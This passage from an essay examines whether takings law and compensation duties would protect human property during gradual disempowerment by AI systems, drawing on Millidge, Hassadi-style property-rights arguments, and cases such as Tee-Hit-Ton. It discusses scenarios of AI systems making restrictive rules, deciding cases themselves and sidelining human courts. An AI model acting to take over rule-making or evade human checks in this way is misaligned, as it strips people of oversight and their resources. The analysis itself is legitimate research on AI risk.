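Owning capital might not be enough to keep people in control. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, Millidge (2024) supposes that people start out owning all capital and that the transition is peaceful. Their share still shrinks, because the fastest growth comes from new kinds of capital and newcomers capture some of the gains. If people keep a fraction k of their share in each round of growth, they own k^n of the economy after n rounds. If they lose 1 percent of their share each round, they own half the economy after 69 rounds and a tenth after about 230. Millidge thinks newcomers have probably captured more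 than half the value in past economic revolutions. At that rate, the human share would fall below 1 percent within seven rounds.

The historical example is Europe's landed aristocracy, which owned most capital when the Industrial Revolution began and lost its dominance within two centuries. A reader replied that the nobles' heirs are still very rich on average. That is compatible with the argument, since Millidge expects people to live much better than now while their share dwindles. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, instead expect the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated AI investors to end up controlling the galaxies under full automation. Some people would then keep an enormous share, but most would have very little.

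Takings law would not cover most of these losses. The government owes nothing to an owner who sells a farm to a data centre, or to someone whose fortune grows more slowly than everyone else's. Only losses caused by rules about how property may be used, like those in the valley, resemble a regulatory taking.

### Whether AI systems would uphold human property

Other writers think AI systems would have their own reasons to respect what people own. In *Prefer Law to Values*, the economist Robin Hanson (2009) compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need the locals to be law-abiding enough to respect their property.

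Several proposals would give AI systems legal rights. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that AI systems with legal freedoms would have less reason to deceive people, because they could pursue their goals openly. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue, so that they and humans would both gain more from trade than from violence.

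In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that once AI systems outcompete people, humanity's whole stake in the future depends on today's laws, contracts and property rights surviving. Patel compares people with American pensioners, who receive roughly a fifth of what high earners make because those earners find it easier to pay the tax than to become outlaws. A reader objected that groups that lost all their economic power have rarely kept political power. The comparison also leaves out that pensioners vote and that the workers who support them expect to grow old.

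*Might law save us from uncaring AI* begins by observing that a more powerful creature seems to gain by taking someone's property if it is worth more than the cost of stealing it plus whatever the owner would produce with it. Guive Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI labs, thinks this leaves out the largest cost. In *The case for AI property rights*, he asks why the other 49 states do not amend the Constitution and divide up Alaska's property, worth roughly $1 trillion. They could win a war against Alaska, but everyone would then fear being next and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks confiscated land and factories, Russian industrial output fell by about 80 percent, though a civil war contributed to that.

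Assadi discussed the idea in AXRP's *48 - Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), a podcast interview. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could cut off owners who produce nothing while still protecting everyone useful. Assadi answered that each AI system will expect newer ones to make it obsolete, and will want its savings to be safe when that happens.

This is a good argument against total seizure in a world of many AI systems. As Assadi accepts, it fails if a single system outgrows the rest of the world economy. It is also much weaker against small restrictions. An AI system that never irrigates would lose little from a ban on irrigation, and Americans have kept investing for a century under restrictions that courts rarely make governments pay for. AI systems could leave American property law unchanged and still adopt the valley's ten rules without paying compensation.

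In the AXRP interview, Assadi described a precedent for taking most but not all of a people's land. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native American tribes to adopt modern farming, which might require only a tenth of their land. The United States could then take the rest in exchange for ploughs and training. Assadi called this policy economically rational but did not call it just. As in the valley, the reasoning was that the land was worth more in another use.

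### An argument for payment

None of these writers considers what takings law would require after a series of restrictions, so extending the law to their scenarios is a matter of inference. An argument that the rule-makers owe people compensation might run as follows:

1. People own the resources.
2. The restrictions together destroy most of what the resources are worth to people, or most of what people can do with them.
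3. Those who benefit do not carry a comparable burden.
4. Anyone who deprives owners of most of their property for the benefit of others owes them compensation, even if the loss comes in many small steps.
5. The rule-makers therefore owe people compensation.

The fourth statement combines the principle in *Armstrong* with the idea of creeping expropriation. American courts have not accepted it for separate rules that are each valid, but several theories of compensation support it when the same group keeps losing. In the valley, the firms could also afford to pay, since they could give the owners all $80 billion and still be $40 billion ahead.

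### Who owns humanity's resources

People with recorded title have the simplest claims, but paying only them would leave out everyone who owns no land. If a tenth of the population held nine-tenths of the land by value, that tenth would receive nine-tenths of the money. States also own a great deal and could claim on behalf of their citizens, but a state might itself be making the rules.

Humanity as a whole has no deed to anything, and the closest precedent for its position is *Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955). The Tee-Hit-Tons, a clan of about 65 Tlingit people in Alaska, claimed more than 350,000 acres in and near the Tongass National Forest, which they said their ancestors had always used. In 1951 the government sold the timber there to a private company, and the clan sued for compensation. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them, holding that the government must pay for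 land that Congress has declared a tribe may keep permanently, but that occupation Congress has merely permitted is "not a property right" and the government may end it without paying.

The Tee-Hit-Tons held their land in common, and any member could use any part that nobody else was using. The Court thought this "more a claim of sovereignty than of ownership". It distinguished an earlier case from the Philippines, in which a farmer with no written title had kept 370 acres that his grandfather had fenced. On this reasoning, a family's claim to its fenced farm would be much stronger than humanity's claim to the oceans or the atmosphere.

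Three dissenting justices thought Congress had recognised the clan's rights in 1884, when it provided that Alaska's Indians "shall not be disturbed" in possession of land they used or claimed. The same law left the terms of ownership to future legislation, which Congress had still not passed seventy years later. The majority decided that the 1884 law had only preserved the status quo. People who accepted a similar promise from an AI-run government before its terms were settled could end up with as little as the clan did.

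Most human landowners start from a stronger position than the Tee-Hit-Tons, because governments already recognise their titles and an AI-run government might inherit that law. But the cost of recognising title can be a reason not to. The U.S. Supreme Court mentioned the government's warning that pending claims would reach $9 billion with interest if unrecognised title were property. In a related case, tribes had won $3 million for their land and $14 million in interest, but they lost the interest when the Court decided that an act of Congress, not the Constitution, entitled them to payment. The more AI systems want human land, the more their government would save by finding that people never owned it. Denying title for that reason is morally indefensible, because it lets the government that takes the land decide whether anyone owned it.

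### What people had to begin with

A natural baseline is the date when people lost the power to vote a restriction down, since until then they were restricting themselves. But there may be no such date in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, because elections continue while politicians rely more and more on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. People could avoid the problem by choosing a date in advance, as Florida did in its 1995 statute, and recording what they could do with their land and water on that day.

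Unclaimed resources are a bigger problem. Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the sun's output, so almost all the resources people might one day use belong to no one. Humanity could not win compensation for losing them under takings law, because a claimant must show an existing property interest. A moral claim could rest on John Locke's view that people may take unowned things only if they leave "enough, and as good" for others. On that view, humanity might be entitled to some of the solar system without ever having reached it. But Locke's condition supports only a share, and AI systems might deserve shares too if their interests matter morally.

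### Richer people with fewer choices

Suppose people begin with property worth $1,000 trillion, which is all the wealth there is. A century later total wealth has reached $100,000 trillion. Human property is worth $3,000 trillion under the rules then in force and would be worth $12,000 trillion without them. People may live on or farm only a tenth of their land, and they lease the rest to AI-run firms. Whether they have lost anything depends on the measure:

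| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Value of human property compared with the start | Up 200% |
| Value under the rules compared with value without them | Down 75% |
| Human share of all wealth | Down 97% |
| Land where people may live or farm | Down 90% |

American courts normally compare a property's value with and without a rule, so economic growth would not cancel the loss. If a court added up all the rules, it would arrive at the 75 percent figure, which could be inflated for the same reason as the Oregon claims. The fall in humanity's share would not count, since nobody holds title to a percentage of the world's wealth.

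The last row matters most to people who need somewhere to live, and takings law deals with it worst. An owner who can lease land for computing still has an economically beneficial use for it, so there would be no total taking under *Lucas*, even if no human could live there. Under *Penn Central*, a court would consider the owner's return, which might be high.

The choice of denominator could also hide the loss. One valley is trivial compared with everything humanity owns, but its residents have lost their home. The Canadian judge in the Blueberry River case avoided this mistake by considering the territory that the First Nation itself used.

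### Rules that burden only one side

AI systems don't eat, so they could ban irrigation for everyone in a valley, obey the ban themselves, and lose nothing. The same could be true of every other rule they made. Reciprocity of advantage therefore depends on what people get back from a rule, not on whether the rule applies to everyone.

People might get something back by owning shares in the firms that gain. They would break even if they owned two-thirds of those firms, because their $8 billion loss is two-thirds of the firms' $12 billion gain. With 90 percent they would come out $2.8 billion ahead on every rule, but with 3 percent they would recover only $360 million and lose more than $7.6 billion. Early rules could therefore compensate people on average, though a farmer who owned no shares would still lose from each one. An identical rule could be unfair decades later only because the human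 share had shrunk, as Millidge predicts, and a court that relied on the early rules as precedents might not notice.

### Whether money would be enough

If people paid the taxes that funded their compensation, they would partly be paying themselves. This problem would fade as AI-run firms paid more of the taxes, but the state would then have less reason to care what citizens wanted. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to governments that rely on oil revenue. People would depend on the compensation but have little power to make the state keep paying it.

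Compensation also helps only if the money can replace what was lost. The valley's owners could spend $80 billion on a similar valley elsewhere, but that would not replace their loss if the same rules applied there. If AI-run firms had bid up the price of unrestricted land tenfold, the money would buy only a tenth as much. In the harsher outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, markets might stop supplying some necessities because serving AI systems was more profitable.

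Payments linked to the price of land and energy would help people if prices rose, but not if there were no land or energy to buy. A guaranteed quantity of land, water and power that no later rule could restrict would protect them better. The cap on new disturbance in Blueberry's settlement is similar, because it limits the total disturbance instead of putting a price on each loss.

### A legal duty and a moral one

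The Takings Clause restrains only American governments, so it does not stop an AI-run firm from outbidding people for land. It is also useless if judges cannot or will not enforce it. A large enough majority could repeal it, as Assadi's Alaska example assumes. AI systems could get much the same result by deciding the cases themselves, or by drafting laws too complicated for human owners to challenge. In *Tee-Hit-Ton*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an 1823 decision: "Conquest gives a title which the Courts of the conqueror cannot deny". People would have an enforceable right to compensation only while the courts were independent of those who gained from the restrictions.

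A moral duty to compensate can exist without a court to enforce it, but someone has to be capable of bearing it. AI systems that understand reasons and can choose how to act might owe the duty themselves. Otherwise it would fall on the people and companies that let the AI systems make the rules or profited from the results. If people had voted to hand over this power, their own claim would be weaker, though they probably could not give up their grandchildren's claims.

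The economic reasons for paying would change as well. AI systems could value property and process claims cheaply, so Michelman's settlement costs would nearly disappear, which favours payment. But his demoralization costs would also shrink, because an economy that does not need people loses little when they work and invest less. The remaining demoralization costs would be the owners' distress and, if Assadi is right, the worry of AI systems that expect to become obsolete. An argument from fairness is more dependable here because it does not require people to be economically useful.

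### The case against any duty

The best argument against compensation is that people were never entitled to a world arranged for their benefit. Freyfogle argues that they own only what valid law recognises at the time. Few would say that Europe owed its nobles compensation when industrialists overtook them. One reader of Millidge's essay argued that a peaceful loss of human control need not be bad, if AI systems deserve a part in the future in the way that human children do.

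AI systems would also have created much of the value that people were claiming. Desert land, for example, might be very valuable only because someone wanted to put computers there. People's ownership of some property might even be illegitimate. In the AXRP interview, Assadi said that people would no longer own AI systems once those systems had property rights, and compared this with the end of slavery; few people now think that slaveholders deserved payment.

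These points are convincing about humanity's share of wealth and the gains that AI systems create, but less so about the valley. The nobles declined largely because other people grew richer, whereas the valley's owners lost uses they already had, under rules that mainly benefited others.

The claim that another use is worth more also needs care, because it depends on what people can afford. Suppose the residents can pay at most $10 billion to keep their water but would not willingly sell it for less than $50 billion. The firms' $12 billion is more than the residents can pay but far less than they would accept. Each uncompensated rule leaves the residents poorer, so they can offer less the next time, and the firms' use looks even more valuable by comparison. If rule-makers consider only who would pay more, people could lose every time, even when they care far more about the outcome.

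### What payment could justify

Ordinary eminent domain requires a public use as well as payment, and the owner normally belongs to the public that benefits and can vote against the officials responsible. If people no longer had a real say in government, compensation would put a price on their loss without making the taking legitimate. The Court conceded in *Tee-Hit-Ton* that when tribes gave up millions of acres for blankets, food and trinkets, "it was not a sale, but the conquerors' will". A better price would have left the tribes richer but still unable to refuse.

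Payment comes closest to justifying a loss when the owner can buy a good substitute, such as another field. Kulveit and colleagues are most concerned that people will lose the power to influence what happens next, and no payment can buy a substitute for that. Having to pay compensation might still discourage an AI-run government from adopting some rules, but if the gains were large enough, it would pay and adopt them anyway. People who wanted to keep particular uses of the Earth would therefore need a limit on the restrictions themselves, set while they could still enforce it.
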